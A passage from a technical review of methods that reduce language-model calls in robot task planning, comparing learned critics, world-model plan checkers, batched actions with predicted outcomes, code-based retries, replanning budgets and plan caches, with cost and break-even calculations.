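ReAd-S made a third fewer calls than RoCo. ReAd-J made about as many calls as ReAct, Reflexion and MindAgent, but it succeeded more often and took slightly fewer steps. Planning for all the robots together reduced the number of calls more than adding a critic did.

The success rates differed most on the long tasks. Both versions of ReAd completed the longest recipe in every run, while the other methods succeeded in 40% to 60% of runs.

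#### Resetting the task

The researchers also reset the sandwich task partway through without telling the planner, so the history in its prompt no longer matched what was on the table. In another version of RoCo, the prompt described the reset.

| Reset | ReAd-S | RoCo | RoCo, told of the reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 80% | – |
| At step 1 | 100% | 70% | 90% |
| At step 2 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
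| At step 3 | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The critic scores each action using the current state, so an outdated history doesn't affect its score. This probably helped ReAd-S recover, but the limit of 15 steps also put RoCo at a disadvantage. RoCo normally took 11.5 steps, so a reset at step 3 would raise its total to about 14.5 even if it recovered immediately. Some of its failed runs may have been nearly finished. When RoCo was told of the reset at step 3, it used fewer calls than ReAd-S, 40.0 compared with 49.1.

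#### Removing the threshold

In one test, Zhang and colleagues kept the scores in the prompt but stopped sending low-scoring actions back. On the hardest sweeping task, this lowered the success rate from 80% to 60% for both versions of ReAd, a difference of only two runs out of ten for each. The number of calls did not fall for either version, and for ReAd-J it rose from 16.4 to 19.1, so rejecting actions did not add to the total.

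#### Overcooked

In the game *Overcooked-AI*, two cooks must put onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. ReAd-J succeeded in 40% of runs in a cramped kitchen and 30% in a kitchen divided in two, while ReAct, Reflexion, MindAgent and Central Plan never succeeded.

The time limits were strict. Delivering the soup in the divided kitchen took at least 22 steps and the limit was 25, so a planner that wasted more than three steps failed. The other methods' zeros therefore don't show that they could never deliver it.

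ReAd-J also had training data that the other methods lacked. Its critic learned from about 128 episodes controlled by a human expert for the cramped kitchen and 2,048 for the divided one. Even so, the critic sometimes approved unreasonable actions in the divided kitchen, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to situations unlike those in its training data.

### The cost of training the critic

The call counts in these tests leave out the work of collecting episodes and training the critic. The appendix gives the number of tokens used in all the robot-arm tests:

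| Method | Planning | Training data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAd-S | 9 million | 7 million | 16 million |
| RoCo | 24 million | – | 24 million |
| ReAd-J | 6 million | 7 million | 13 million |
| ReAct | 11 million | – | 11 million |

With the tokens used for training data included, ReAd-S still used fewer tokens than RoCo, but ReAd-J used more than ReAct. If these figures cover the 140 test runs, ReAd-J saved about 36,000 tokens per test run compared with ReAct, so it would need about 200 runs of the same tasks to save as many tokens as its training data required. ReAd-S would need about 65 runs when compared with RoCo.

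The figure of 7 million tokens for training data may be too low. The sweeping and sorting tasks alone needed about 4,100 episodes, which leaves an average of at most 1,700 tokens per episode, while ReAd-J's test runs used about 43,000 tokens each. Some training episodes may have been much shorter or may not have required a language model at every step, but the paper does not explain the difference. For *Overcooked-AI*, the table lists no training tokens because a person controlled the cooks, which took that person's time instead.

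Training also takes environment steps. The hardest sweeping task needed about 1,400 episodes, or 19,600 steps if each episode lasted 14. ReAd-S saved only 0.7 steps per run compared with RoCo on this task, so it would take about 28,000 runs to offset the training steps. ReAd-S also raised the success rate from 60% to 80%, which could matter more than the steps saved. The training steps run quickly in a simulator but could take weeks on a real robot.

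The critic is useful only for tasks similar to those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues list separate amounts of data for each difficulty level of the sweeping and sorting tasks. A new arrangement of objects may require new episodes for the critic, while a validator can often handle it with a new task file. The episodes also have to include mistakes. On the hardest sweeping task, adding a human expert's episodes did not improve the results, possibly because an expert rarely reaches the bad states that a language model can get into.

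Using a language model as the critic avoids this training but adds LLM calls. In *Integrating Retrospective Framework in Multi-Robot Collaboration* (2025), one language model uses feedback from the environment to criticise another's plans. The paper reports a success rate of 33% on RoCo's rope task, compared with 27% for RoCo. The survey *Large Language Models for Multi-Robot Systems* (2025) estimates that this arrangement roughly doubles the overhead of LLM calls.

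### When waiting changes the state

ReAd's formula assumes that nothing changes while all the robots wait. This is reasonable for cubes on a table, but not for a pot of soup, which keeps cooking. Suppose that *V* is 0.60 now and would rise to 0.66 after one more step of cooking. With *γ* = 0.95, the value of waiting is 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627. The formula divides this by *γ* to estimate the current *V*, and gets 0.66 instead of 0.60.

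Every advantage is then too low by 0.06. An action with *Q* = 0.64 has a true advantage of +0.04 but gets a score of −0.02, so the program rejects it. Waiting has a true advantage of +0.027 but gets a score of −0.033. The program could therefore reject waiting when the cooks' best choice is to let the soup cook.

Zhang and colleagues used ReAd-J, the version that relies on this formula, in *Overcooked-AI*. They set the cooking time to two steps, so the error could affect only a small part of each run, but they don't correct for it in the main paper or the appendix. The same problem would arise with a kettle coming to the boil, ice cream melting or a person moving around the room. Training a second network to estimate *V* directly would remove the need for the assumption.

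### Learned world models as plan checkers

ReAd's critic scores an action without predicting its result. Other systems use a learned world model to predict the result and then judge the predicted state, which can help when the result depends on several actions in a row.

*Reflective Planning* (Feng, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses an image generator to picture the table after a series of proposed actions. A vision-language model, which reads both images and text, can then revise its next action based on the picture. Looking five actions ahead takes six calls to this model and five generated images for every action the robot carries out. The image generator's training data included a few test examples, which could make the results better than they would be on new tasks.

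*Verify2Act* uses a world model that predicts a compact set of image features instead of a full picture. GPT-4o proposes three plans, and the world model predicts the features after each action. A critic checks whether each predicted state follows plausibly from the one before and estimates the probability that the last state meets the goal. If no plan passes, GPT-4o can replan up to twice.

This method succeeded in 83.3% of attempts on a small robot arm, which tried each of six block-moving tasks ten times. When the arm carried out GPT-4o's first plan without a check, it succeeded in 53.3%. A version that generated full pictures, like the system of Feng and colleagues, succeeded in 46.7%, because the pictures were often unreliable.

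Correcting plans can account for at most 7 points of the 30-point improvement, because GPT-4o's first plan was wrong in only about 4 of 60 attempts. The rest came from fewer failed grasps and placements, although all the methods used the same skills. Some of the chosen plans may have been easier to carry out, or the difference may be partly due to chance.

The check also added about 21 seconds to each planning call. Plans were wrong in 6.7% of attempts, so even a check that caught every wrong plan and never rejected a good one would save time only if each wrong plan wasted more than about five minutes. An average attempt without the check took 81 seconds, so the time saved would not justify the check on these tasks, although preventing damage might.

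The case for checking was stronger in a simulated assembly task with cluttered parts, where it raised the success rate from 17% to 58%. But 38% of the plans that the critic accepted still failed. In the version with full pictures, only 21% of accepted plans failed, but each prediction took 5.1 seconds instead of 0.08.

A poor world model can also make a critic's approval useless for predicting whether a plan will work. When *Verify2Act* used a simpler world model with no memory of earlier images, the critic had not approved 38% of the plans the robot carried out. These unapproved plans succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 59% for the approved ones.

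#### Where the computing takes place

Several recent systems for choosing robot movements differ in what the critic evaluates. *Robot Critics that Sweat the Small Stuff* (2026) generates the final image for each possible movement and has a vision-language model compare the images in pairs, which means 28 pairs for eight movements. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) trains a small network to score the world model's internal states, so it needs neither generated images nor calls to a vision-language model. *DexWAC* (2026) uses its world model only to train the critic, which can then rank movements without predicting their results.

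These methods reduce the work during execution, but they still need a critic that can judge actions for the task. *Grounded World Model* (2026) predicts the future in a representation shared by video and text, so it can measure how closely the prediction matches a written goal. One model can therefore serve many tasks.

Another way to avoid training on each task is to learn from videos of people. In *Planning with Reasoning using Vision Language World Model*, Chen, Moutakanni and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on 180,000 videos of activities such as cooking. They also trained a critic to rate a sensible next step above an unrelated one, and steps in their original order above shuffled ones. Shuffling produces errors such as putting an apple in the fridge before opening the door, so the critic could learn to detect such errors without anyone labelling them.

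Human raters judged that the critic improved the plans, but their ratings don't show that a robot could carry them out. People in videos can usually use both hands, so the critic might approve opening the fridge while holding the apple, which a one-armed robot can't do.

#### How far to trust a score

*Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well a critic ranks actions in the text game ALFWorld. At each step, a small language model proposed four actions. Choosing the most common proposal led to success in 56.9% of games. Trying each action in a copy of the game and choosing the one whose result the critic scored highest raised this to 70.4%. When a learned world model predicted the results instead, the success rate was 66.4%, so most of the gain remained without trying the actions in a copy of the game.

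The critic was much less accurate on individual comparisons, ranking only 57% of pairs of actions correctly, where guessing would give 50%. It was right 71% of the time among the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in score, but only 53% of the time among the half with the smallest. If ReAd's critic behaves similarly, a threshold near zero will reject many actions for differences that are little more than noise. Rejecting only actions with clearly negative scores would avoid some needless replanning but let through more poor actions.

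The world model's errors were concentrated in predictions where an action revealed new objects. It was exactly right only 26% of the time in those cases, compared with 99.7% when the result followed from what the agent had already seen. For example, a learned world model can predict that opening a drawer will leave it open, but it can't reliably predict what is inside.

Gao and colleagues then used the critic and world model to train the language model itself. It succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% under the standard training method with about the same amount of practice in the game. The trained model chose its actions alone, so the critic and world model added no queries during play.

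## Querying the model less often during execution

With ReAct, the planner makes a new LLM call after every action, even when nothing unexpected has happened. If the robot opens the fridge as planned, the next call repeats a long prompt to add one fact that the model had already predicted. A robot can skip many of these calls without losing much, as long as it has another way to detect, using less computation, that the plan no longer fits the room.

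### When another call is worth its cost

Russell and Wefald's *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) gives the classical rule that more reasoning is worthwhile only if its expected benefit exceeds its cost. *Learning to select computations* (2017) formalizes this by defining the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the agent's decision from performing it and then continuing optimally, minus the cost of computing. The agent should stop thinking and act when no available computation has a positive value.

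Suppose an LLM call takes 8 seconds and correcting a bad plan saves 60. If the last action went as expected, the call may have a 2% chance of leading to a useful correction, so it saves 1.2 seconds on average and isn't worth making. If the action failed, the chance may be 70%, and the call saves 42 seconds on average.

*Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning* (2021) notes that the exact value of a further computation is generally too hard to compute. A common shortcut is to assume that the agent will act after at most one more computation. Hay, Russell and colleagues prove in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that whenever this shortcut favours more computing, the optimal rule does too. But an agent using the shortcut tends to stop computing too early. If a robot will change its plan only if two separate checks both find a fault, the shortcut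 gives the first check no value, because that check alone can't change the decision.

Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent performs, on average, no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. If knowing everything about the kitchen would save 40 seconds and each call takes 8 seconds, the robot should make at most five calls on average.

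The robot systems below don't calculate these values. They use simple signals that a new call is likely to be useful:

| Technique | What the robot follows between calls | What leads to the next call |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation checking | A short batch of actions | An outcome that differs from the prediction, or the end of the batch |
| Checks in code | A program with its own tests and retries | The end of the program, or an error in it |
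| Call budget | The current plan | A trigger, once a waiting period has passed |
| Progress signal | A trained controller | Progress that stalls |
| Plan tree | Plans written at the start | A choice between branches |
| Plan cache | Common sequences from earlier runs | A situation with no suitable entry, plus regular background calls |

### Comparing outcomes with expectations

In *AdaPlanner* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023), a language model writes its plan as a Python program divided into subgoals. Each subgoal ends with an assertion, a line of code that tests whether a condition is true. While the assertions hold, the program continues without calling the model for a new plan, though it can still call the model to extract a detail from the environment's reply.

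In one ALFWorld task, the robot had to put clean lettuce on a table. The plan included finding and cleaning the lettuce but left out picking it up and going to the sink. The assertion checked the game's reply for the word "clean" and failed. The program then gave the model the robot's location, what it was holding, and its last three actions with the game's replies. The model added the missing steps, and the robot resumed from that subgoal instead of starting again.

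With GPT-3, AdaPlanner solved 91.8% of the 134 ALFWorld tasks and took 15.6 actions on average, while ReAct solved 61.9% and took 25.8. The assertions may account for only part of this difference, because the code format itself also seems to have helped a great deal. In a test with GPT-3.5, replacing the code with ordinary language lowered AdaPlanner's success rate from 81% to 46%.

An assertion at the end of a subgoal can also leave an error unnoticed for several actions, and it can test only facts the program can read. For example, the program can search a text game's reply for the word "clean", but it can't check a camera image that way.

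#### A prediction for every action

Zhu and colleagues check more often and describe the expected outcomes in ordinary language. Their method works as follows:

1. The model writes up to five actions in one call, with a short prediction of what each will do.
2. The robot carries out an action, and a checker compares the result with the prediction.
3. If they match, the robot continues with the next action.
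4. If they don't match, the program discards the remaining actions and calls the model with the latest observation.

For text, a small model measures how similar the prediction and the observation are in meaning, so the check needs no LLM call. For images, a vision-language model makes the comparison, and the token counts below include its calls.

In ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, the robot tried to put a glass cup into an oven with its door closed. Without checks, the robot continued with the remaining steps in its batch, switching on the empty oven and waiting, whereas with checks the program discarded those steps and requested a new plan.

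The table compares three ways of executing plans in ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and EB-Habitat, a simulated household with camera images. Rewards are out of 100. Token use gives output tokens more weight because they cost more, and is relative to one action per call.

| Method | ALFWorld: reward | Tokens | ScienceWorld: reward | Tokens | EB-Habitat: reward | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 88.8 | 1.00 | 89.4 | 1.00 | 66.9 | 1.00 |
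| Batches without checks | 83.6 | 0.57 | 82.6 | 0.41 | 56.6 | 0.38 |
| Batches with predictions | 88.6 | 0.65 | 88.9 | 0.69 | 67.8 | 0.71 |

Batching without checks lowered the reward by 5 to 10 points. Using the predictions recovered almost all of that loss while keeping much of the saving. Across 28 comparisons with one action per call, some combining the method with others such as Reflexion, the average difference in reward was 0.05 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.34 to +0.43. The comparisons share models and tasks, so the true uncertainty may be somewhat larger.

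Batching still costs less than ReAct when prompts are cached. With two small Qwen models on ALFWorld, it cost 70% and 59% as much as ReAct without caching, and 65% and 53% as much with it. Even with caching, the model has to generate new reasoning in every call, and batching reduces the number of calls.

#### When a prediction is not worth writing

Predictions use output tokens, and some predictions are useless. A robot can't reliably predict what it will find in a drawer, so Zhu and colleagues don't request predictions for actions that gather information. If a batch contains a search followed by another action, the program discards the later action, because the model wrote it without knowing what the search would reveal.

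The saving depends on this exception. On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, one action per call used 3.79 million weighted tokens. Batches with predictions used 2.45 million, but requiring a prediction for every action raised this to 3.96 million, more than ReAct used. Batching only the search actions, such as opening several drawers in a row, used 3.23 million without any predictions and achieved the same reward. About 42% of the saving therefore came from not consulting the model between search actions.

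#### Waiting for a reported failure

Zhu and colleagues also tested a simpler method that runs each batch until the environment reports a failed action. It used fewer tokens than the prediction method, but its reward was 3.7 points lower on ALFWorld and 5.2 points lower on ScienceWorld.

On ScienceWorld with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, batches without checks scored 76.0, replanning on reported failures scored 81.2, and predictions scored 86.4. Replanning on reported failures therefore gave about half the improvement that predictions did. On ALFWorld with Qwen3.5-9B, it gave less than a third, but the two methods differed by only five tasks out of 134, so that share is uncertain.

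The comparison also depends on what the environment reports. A robot that closes its gripper beside a pear may get no error message, but an image of the empty gripper contradicts the prediction that the robot is holding the pear. Predictions may add little if the robot's controllers already report missed grasps and blocked movements reliably.

#### Errors in the comparison, and plans that only seem to work

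The text checker was nearly perfect in a sample of 300 comparisons from each text game. The vision-language model, which compared images, was less accurate. It classified the result correctly in 202 of 232 cases where the action had failed, but in only 44 of 68 where the action had succeeded and changed the scene. A later check may still catch a wrong result that the model accepts.

On EB-Habitat, the checker found that only 29% of the outcomes it examined matched the predictions. Each mismatch ended the batch and led to a new model call, which helps explain why the saving was smaller than on ALFWorld.

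Expectations can also come true when the strategy is wrong. If the robot slices salad on a contaminated cutting board, every prediction about the knife and the lettuce may be correct, so the checker never triggers a new plan. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also note that the check comes after the action, which is too late if the action can't be undone. ReAct doesn't prevent either problem, but it lets the model revise its plan after each step.

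### Letting code test and retry

Many results need no language model to interpret them. If the gripper closes completely, it has missed the apple, and a short program can try again. Si, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Fewer Tokens, Better Action*, built a system called PyRUA-Lean that lets GPT-6 Astra write such programs while it controls a robot. This is a simplified example of what it might write:

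```
for attempt in range(3):
    robo.move_to(apple)
    grip = robo.set_gripper("close")
    if grip.holding:
        break

if not grip.holding:
    robo.show("wrist camera")
```

The robot tries to grasp the apple up to three times and stops as soon as it is holding something. It sends an image to the model only if all three attempts fail. The whole sequence takes one LLM call.

The usual alternative is tool calling, in which the model requests one robot function at a time, so an action that depends on the previous result generally needs another call to the model. In the system that Si and colleagues used for comparison, every movement also added three camera images to the conversation, which the model processed again on each later call. PyRUA-Lean keeps intermediate results in the program's memory and returns only what the code prints or requests.

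The comparison covered 700 simulated tasks, and both systems used the same model and robot functions. Calls and costs are averages over the tasks that both systems solved.

| Benchmark | Success, tools | Success, code | Calls, tools | Calls, code | Cost, tools | Cost, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 83.0% | 94.0% | 21.4 | 8.4 | $2.49 | $0.79 |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 60.0% | 69.2% | 12.2 | 8.9 | $1.00 | $0.66 |
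| RoboCasa365, single skills | 78.9% | 86.7% | 10.4 | 5.6 | $0.62 | $0.54 |
| RoboCasa365, several skills | 34.4% | 39.4% | 28.4 | 14.9 | $2.01 | $1.25 |
| All | 63.1% | 71.7% | 17.0 | 8.7 | $1.63 | $0.74 |

Some of the improvement in success comes from the limit on calls, which was 40 per task, or 100 for the longest ones. Code solved 96 tasks that tool calling didn't, and tool calling solved 36 that code didn't. In 52 of those 96 tasks, the tool-calling agent ran out of calls, so it might have solved some of them with a higher limit. In the other 44, it stopped or failed for another reason.

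Code can also do calculations that no single robot function provides. In one task, both agents dropped a moka pot that they were supposed to put on a stove. The agent that wrote code worked out the pot's tilt from points on its lid, turned the pot upright and placed it on the burner.

Reducing the number of images isn't enough by itself. When Si and colleagues changed the tool-calling agent so that it received images only on request, its success rate on LIBERO-PRO fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. On tasks that every version solved, it made more calls than before and used about as many tokens.

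#### What the cost figures leave out

The $0.74 average covers only tasks that both systems solved. On the single-skill tasks in RoboCasa365, the two systems cost about the same once failed attempts are included. One of the available functions was a trained controller that could often complete most of a single-skill task by itself, so the code could save few model calls.

Both agents could also read the benchmark's success signal, which a household robot wouldn't have. Si and colleagues ran another test without it on RoboDojo, a set of 42 tabletop tasks for a two-armed robot. PyRUA-Lean had an average success rate of 51.6%, compared with 32.3% for the leading entry on the public leaderboard and 22.5% for GPT-6 Astra when it chose each arm position directly. The two setups in the last comparison also differed in their prompts, amount of reasoning and method of locating objects, so the code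 doesn't explain the whole difference.

An episode on RoboDojo took 25.7 calls and 12.7 minutes on average and cost about $2.40, or about $4.80 per success. Failed episodes averaged 32.2 calls and successful ones 19.3, so failures used a large share of the budget.

This approach is limited because a program can test only what its functions report. PyRUA-Lean failed every attempt at a task that required pressing buttons a given number of times, while the best trained controller succeeded 96% of the time. One likely reason is that no function reported whether a press had registered, but Si and colleagues didn't analyse the individual failures.

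Automatic retries also make permanent damage more likely, so a robot that has just knocked over a glass should stop and check the scene before it reaches again.

### Waiting rules and token budgets

Even a good trigger can cause too many calls. If a fault persists, the robot may request a new plan at every step, with a longer prompt each time. BRACE, the controller that Liu and colleagues built to handle slow replanning calls, limits how often the robot may replan and how much text each call may contain.

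BRACE uses two waiting periods. After a call, the robot must take at least *δ* steps before it makes another. After a change of plan, it must follow the new plan for at least *ω* steps. The controller allows a call only if

trigger is active **and** steps since last call ≥ *δ* **and** steps since last plan change ≥ *ω*.

With *δ* = 3 and *ω* = 5, a robot that changed its plan at step 10 couldn't replan until step 15, even if something went wrong at step 12. The wait prevents the robot from switching back and forth between plans, but it can also make the robot continue with a plan that has already failed, so BRACE can shorten or skip the wait after repeated failures.

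When BRACE allows a call, it sets a token limit and a deadline. A component called E-RECAP then shortens the prompt. It always keeps the beginning, which usually contains the task, and the end, which contains the latest events. A small network scores the remaining tokens while the language model processes them, and E-RECAP drops those with the lowest scores. This requires access to the model's internal calculations, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't normally provide.

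#### Late calls behind a perfect success rate

In a simulated navigation task, robots without BRACE succeeded in all 30 episodes, but 85.5% of their replanning calls missed a 2.5-second deadline. With BRACE and E-RECAP, the average prompt shrank from 235 tokens to 20, and 4.7% of calls missed the deadline.

The original delays were small, however, with 95% of calls finishing within 2.68 seconds, so nearly all the late ones missed the deadline by less than a fifth of a second. Delays were longer in a simulated traffic junction with eight vehicles, where the slowest 5% of calls took more than 8.5 seconds. BRACE and E-RECAP reduced that figure to 1.6 seconds, again without reducing success.

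Shorter prompts seem to account for most of the reduction in late calls. In the navigation task, E-RECAP without BRACE's waiting rules also cut the share of late calls to below 10%. Keeping only the most recent 20 tokens eliminated late calls.

The choice of which text to remove matters more in longer prompts. In the separate navigation task with up to eight robots, E-RECAP removed 73% of the tokens from the four-robot prompts and lowered the success rate only from 84% to 83%. Removing the same number of tokens at random lowered it to 65%.

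#### Calls that changed nothing, and calls that mattered

Liu and colleagues also tested robots that never replanned. In one set of navigation tasks, these robots succeeded 53.3% of the time, the same as robots that replanned 4.5 times per episode. Replanning did not measurably improve the success rate there, so making the calls faster could only reduce the delay they caused.

In a harder task, robot arms had to pass a shoe. They failed every time without replanning, and also when they replanned without a budget. With BRACE and E-RECAP, they succeeded 80% of the time.

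A real robot arm also did better with fewer calls. It picked up fruit in 8% of attempts with a single plan, 24% with unrestricted replanning and 40% with BRACE and E-RECAP, which cut replanning calls per attempt from 3.4 to 1.9. For pushing a T-shaped block into place, the success rates were 0%, 12% and 32%. These tests changed the waiting rules and the prompts together, so they don't show how much each contributed.

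### Replanning when progress stalls

The controller that moves a robot's arm can also estimate its progress on a subtask. Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained controllers to output a progress value between 0 and 1 with each group of movements, so monitoring needs no extra model call. When the value passes a threshold, such as 0.9, the robot starts the next subtask. If the value stops rising, for example because the gripper has missed a pot, the system calls the planner for help.

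The experiment compared the progress signal with having a vision-language model inspect the scene every five steps. With the strongest of three controllers, the regular inspections took 57.2 calls per episode, while the progress signal led to 0.228, or about one call every four or five episodes. With the weakest controller, the number fell from 109.5 to 1.988. These figures exclude the call that writes the original plan.

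It is less clear how well the robots recovered. With the strongest controller, the planner intervened in 11.4% of episodes, and 61.4% of those succeeded. The failures among them would make up 4.4% of all episodes, but the paper's main results show a total failure rate of only 2.8% for this controller on the same benchmark. The figures for the other two controllers are inconsistent in the same way, so the recovery rates probably come from different runs than the main results.

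The progress value estimates elapsed time. During training, the first frame of each demonstrated movement is labeled 0 and the last 1, and the value rises evenly in between, regardless of what happens to the object. A controller could therefore output steadily rising values while it puts the apple on the wrong shelf. In one case, Lei and colleagues' robot ended several subtasks before achieving their goals. The planner detected the mismatch and repeated a failed pick-and-place action, so the system still needed a check on the result.

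### Reusing plans

The planner can also prepare for several outcomes in advance. In *Tree-Planner*, Hu, Mu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 for 25 or 50 plans at the start of each household task and merged those that began with the same steps. The result is a tree in which each branch is a different way to continue. During execution, the model only has to choose among the branches, so later prompts don't need the worked examples or the general description of the environment.

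This reduced token costs by 53% compared with generating one action at a time without correcting errors. When the robots could correct errors, it reduced costs by 74% compared with retrying the failed step and by 92% compared with rewriting the whole plan. Prompt caching would probably make the savings smaller today.

If an action fails, Tree-Planner goes back to an earlier fork, reverses the actions taken after it and tries another branch. Like InversePrompt's checks, this works only for actions that have an opposite. The tree may also lack a suitable branch if all the original plans share the same mistake.

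#### Learning which step usually comes next

*AgenticCache* (Kim, Wu and Tambe, 2026) takes advantage of repetition in household plans. In one analysis, GPT-5's next step after picking up a target object was to put it in a container 59.7% of the time. The system stores such pairs of consecutive steps with the conditions in which they occurred, such as how many objects the robot was holding. When the robot finishes a step, the system looks up what usually comes next, and the robot continues without waiting for the language model.

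The model still runs in the background. If its output matches the stored step, that cache entry gets a higher score and the system doesn't call the model again until the step is finished. If not, the model's step replaces the current one. The robot waits for the model only when the cache has no suitable entry.

Kim and colleagues tested the system on four benchmarks with three sizes of GPT-5. Compared with calling the model at every step, the system cut running time by 65% on average and token use by 50%, and raised the success rate by 22 percentage points. On a cooking benchmark with the full GPT-5, total running time fell from 12.9 hours to 1.75 hours and the cost fell from $21.00 to $4.40.

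The average gain in success is misleading because three of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, all with the smaller models, account for 87% of it. With the full GPT-5, the average gain was less than two points. The cache also started with steps from successful GPT-5 runs on other tasks, so the smaller models' results partly depended on a stronger model's plans. When GPT-5 started with an empty cache on long transport tasks, its success rate fell slightly, from 82.2% to 80.6%, while running time and cost both fell by nearly half.

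On a transport benchmark, a cache without the background model succeeded 24% of the time, compared with 70.7% when the model could update the cache and replace bad steps. A stored step can still look reasonable after the situation has changed, for instance when another robot has already taken the object.

Robots that share a kitchen can also get in each other's way, because each one follows its own cache. For example, two robots may both go to the same cutting board, since that is what usually comes next, and block each other for several steps before the model's correction arrives.

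## Choosing a check and testing whether it pays

A check that works well for an arm on a laboratory table may be useless in an unfamiliar kitchen, where the robot lacks the facts that the check needs. An engineer can choose a check for a particular robot with this procedure:

1. List the errors that matter. Run the planner without a check on typical tasks, and record how often each error occurs and how much time or damage it causes.
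2. For each error, ask what information would expose it, such as the state of a door or the exact position of a shelf.
3. Find the cheapest check that has this information, and use the break-even rule to decide whether it is worth running.
4. Set the points at which the robot checks its progress and replans.
5. Cap the number of retries, and decide what the robot does when it reaches the cap, such as asking a person.

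The most frequent error may not be the most important. If 20% of plans have steps in the wrong order and each such plan wastes 10 seconds, the average loss is 2 seconds per plan. If only 5% send the robot to the wrong room but each wastes 90 seconds, the average loss is 4.5 seconds.

Ordinary code is often the fastest check. *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), a study of agents that must follow written rules, notes that a check in code takes microseconds, while a language model acting as judge takes seconds and uses tokens. Using a model to test whether the gripper is empty therefore wastes a call. Using code for a check that needs judgment can be worse. If code tests a plan for "serve a meal" by searching for the word "plate", it may approve the plan without properly assessing it.

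### When to check and when to stop retrying

Suppose that a check takes *c* seconds, and that each action takes *t* seconds and goes wrong with probability *q*. After finding an error, the robot has to repeat everything since its last check. If it checks after every *k* actions, the checks take *c*/*k* seconds per action and the repeated work takes about *kqt*. The total is lowest when

*k* = √(*c*/(*qt*)).

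With a 3-second check, 10-second actions and a 3% error rate, the robot should check about every three actions. Checks and repeated work then add 1.9 seconds per action. Checking after every action, or after every ten, would add 3.3 seconds per action.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) derive an exact rule of this kind for language-model agents in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. In their tests with GPT-6 Astra, the rule predicted the best interval between checks at every level of overhead they tried. But it assumes that the agent can return to an earlier state, so a robot needs a separate check before any step it can't undo.

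Retries become less useful because each failure is evidence that the planner can't solve the task at all. We estimated earlier that GPT-4 had a 59% chance of success per attempt on 68% of its Blocksworld problems and no chance on the rest. On those figures, its chance is 40% on the first attempt, 27% after one failure, 16% after two, 8% after three and 3% after four.

In tests by Göbel and colleagues, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote whole plans and needed a median of two attempts on the problems it solved. *Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (2026) found that most of the improvement in database queries came from the first three or four rounds of correction, and that further rounds could harm weaker models' performance. Three or four attempts is therefore a reasonable starting cap for plans tested in a validator. Physical attempts take longer and can cause damage, so they may need a lower cap.

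### A tabletop arm with a good simulator

As an illustration, suppose that 30 of every 100 plans for a tabletop arm are infeasible, a failed attempt wastes 40 seconds, replanning takes 10 seconds, and every replacement plan works. The engineer can run the checks from fastest to slowest, so that each check tests only the plans that passed the previous one.

| Layer | Plans tested | Time per test | Infeasible plans caught | Feasible plans rejected | Time spent | Time saved |
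|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validator | 100 | 0.01 s | 12 of 30 | 0 | 1 s | 480 s |
| Motion planner | 88 | 3 s | 12 of 18 | 2 | 284 s | 480 s |
| Physics engine | 74 | 10 s | 4 of 6 | 0 | 740 s | 160 s |

The time spent on a layer includes replacing the feasible plans it rejects. The validator and the motion planner both save more time than they take, but the physics engine doesn't, because only 8% of the plans that reach it are infeasible.

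Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, give a general rule for moving to a more expensive check. The extra cost should not exceed the loss from an error multiplied by the error rate and by the increase in the share of errors caught. Their analysis is mathematical and uses no data from deployed systems.

The best choice depends on how much time a failed attempt wastes and on the check's false-negative rate. If a person had to rebuild the scene after each failed attempt, so that each one wasted more than 185 seconds, the physics engine would also save time overall. If a motion planner with a short time limit rejected 22 of the 70 feasible plans instead of 2, using it would take slightly more time than it saved.

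*CoTAMP* (2026) uses layers of this kind for two four-legged robots that move boxes together. Code first checks the structure of the plan, for example whether the order of the steps contains a loop. It then places the robots and boxes in a model of the scene at the start and end of each step, and checks that nothing collides and that every foot has support. The system tests the movements between those positions only after the plan passes these checks.

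*ModuLoop* (Yoon et al., 2026) found that, for tabletop arms, simulation gave the most reliable information about which positions the arm could reach. Purely analytical calculations tended to approve positions that were infeasible or led to collisions.

### A home robot in an unmapped kitchen

Suppose a robot is working in an unmapped kitchen, and 40 of every 100 plans are infeasible. Ten contain an ordering mistake that the planner could find from its prompt. The other 30 are infeasible because of something the robot hasn't seen, such as a locked drawer. A failed attempt wastes 60 seconds, and replanning takes 10 seconds.

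A self-critique call takes 4 seconds per plan, or 400 seconds per 100 plans. If it catches 7 of the ordering mistakes in those plans, it saves 420 seconds. But it also wrongly rejects 6 good plans, and replacing them takes another 60 seconds, so the check loses 40 seconds overall. If it rejected only one good plan, it would save 10 seconds overall. On a slower robot that lost 90 seconds per failure, catching the 7 mistakes would save 630 seconds, so the check would save 170 seconds overall even with 6 wrong rejections.

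A quick look at the relevant part of the kitchen may be a better check. If each look takes 5 seconds and the looks expose 15 of the 30 hidden problems, they take 500 seconds in total and save 900. At 10 seconds each, they would take more time than they saved. The robot would find the remaining problems during execution and could replan when an action didn't have the expected result.

A validator is still useful for facts about the robot's own body, such as whether its gripper is full. It should treat unlisted objects as unknown, so the robot searches for them.

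A map can also become unreliable when people move things. In Anand and Singh's model, a check that uses few resources can similarly lose accuracy without anyone noticing. Under their assumptions, once this becomes likely enough, it is best to switch to a check without the same weakness, or to stop checking if that alternative uses too many resources.

### A task with one irreversible step

Suppose a robot has to pour hot soup and 2% of its planned pours would cause a spill. If the engineer accepts at most one spill per 1,000 tasks, the checks together have to catch at least 95% of the bad pours.

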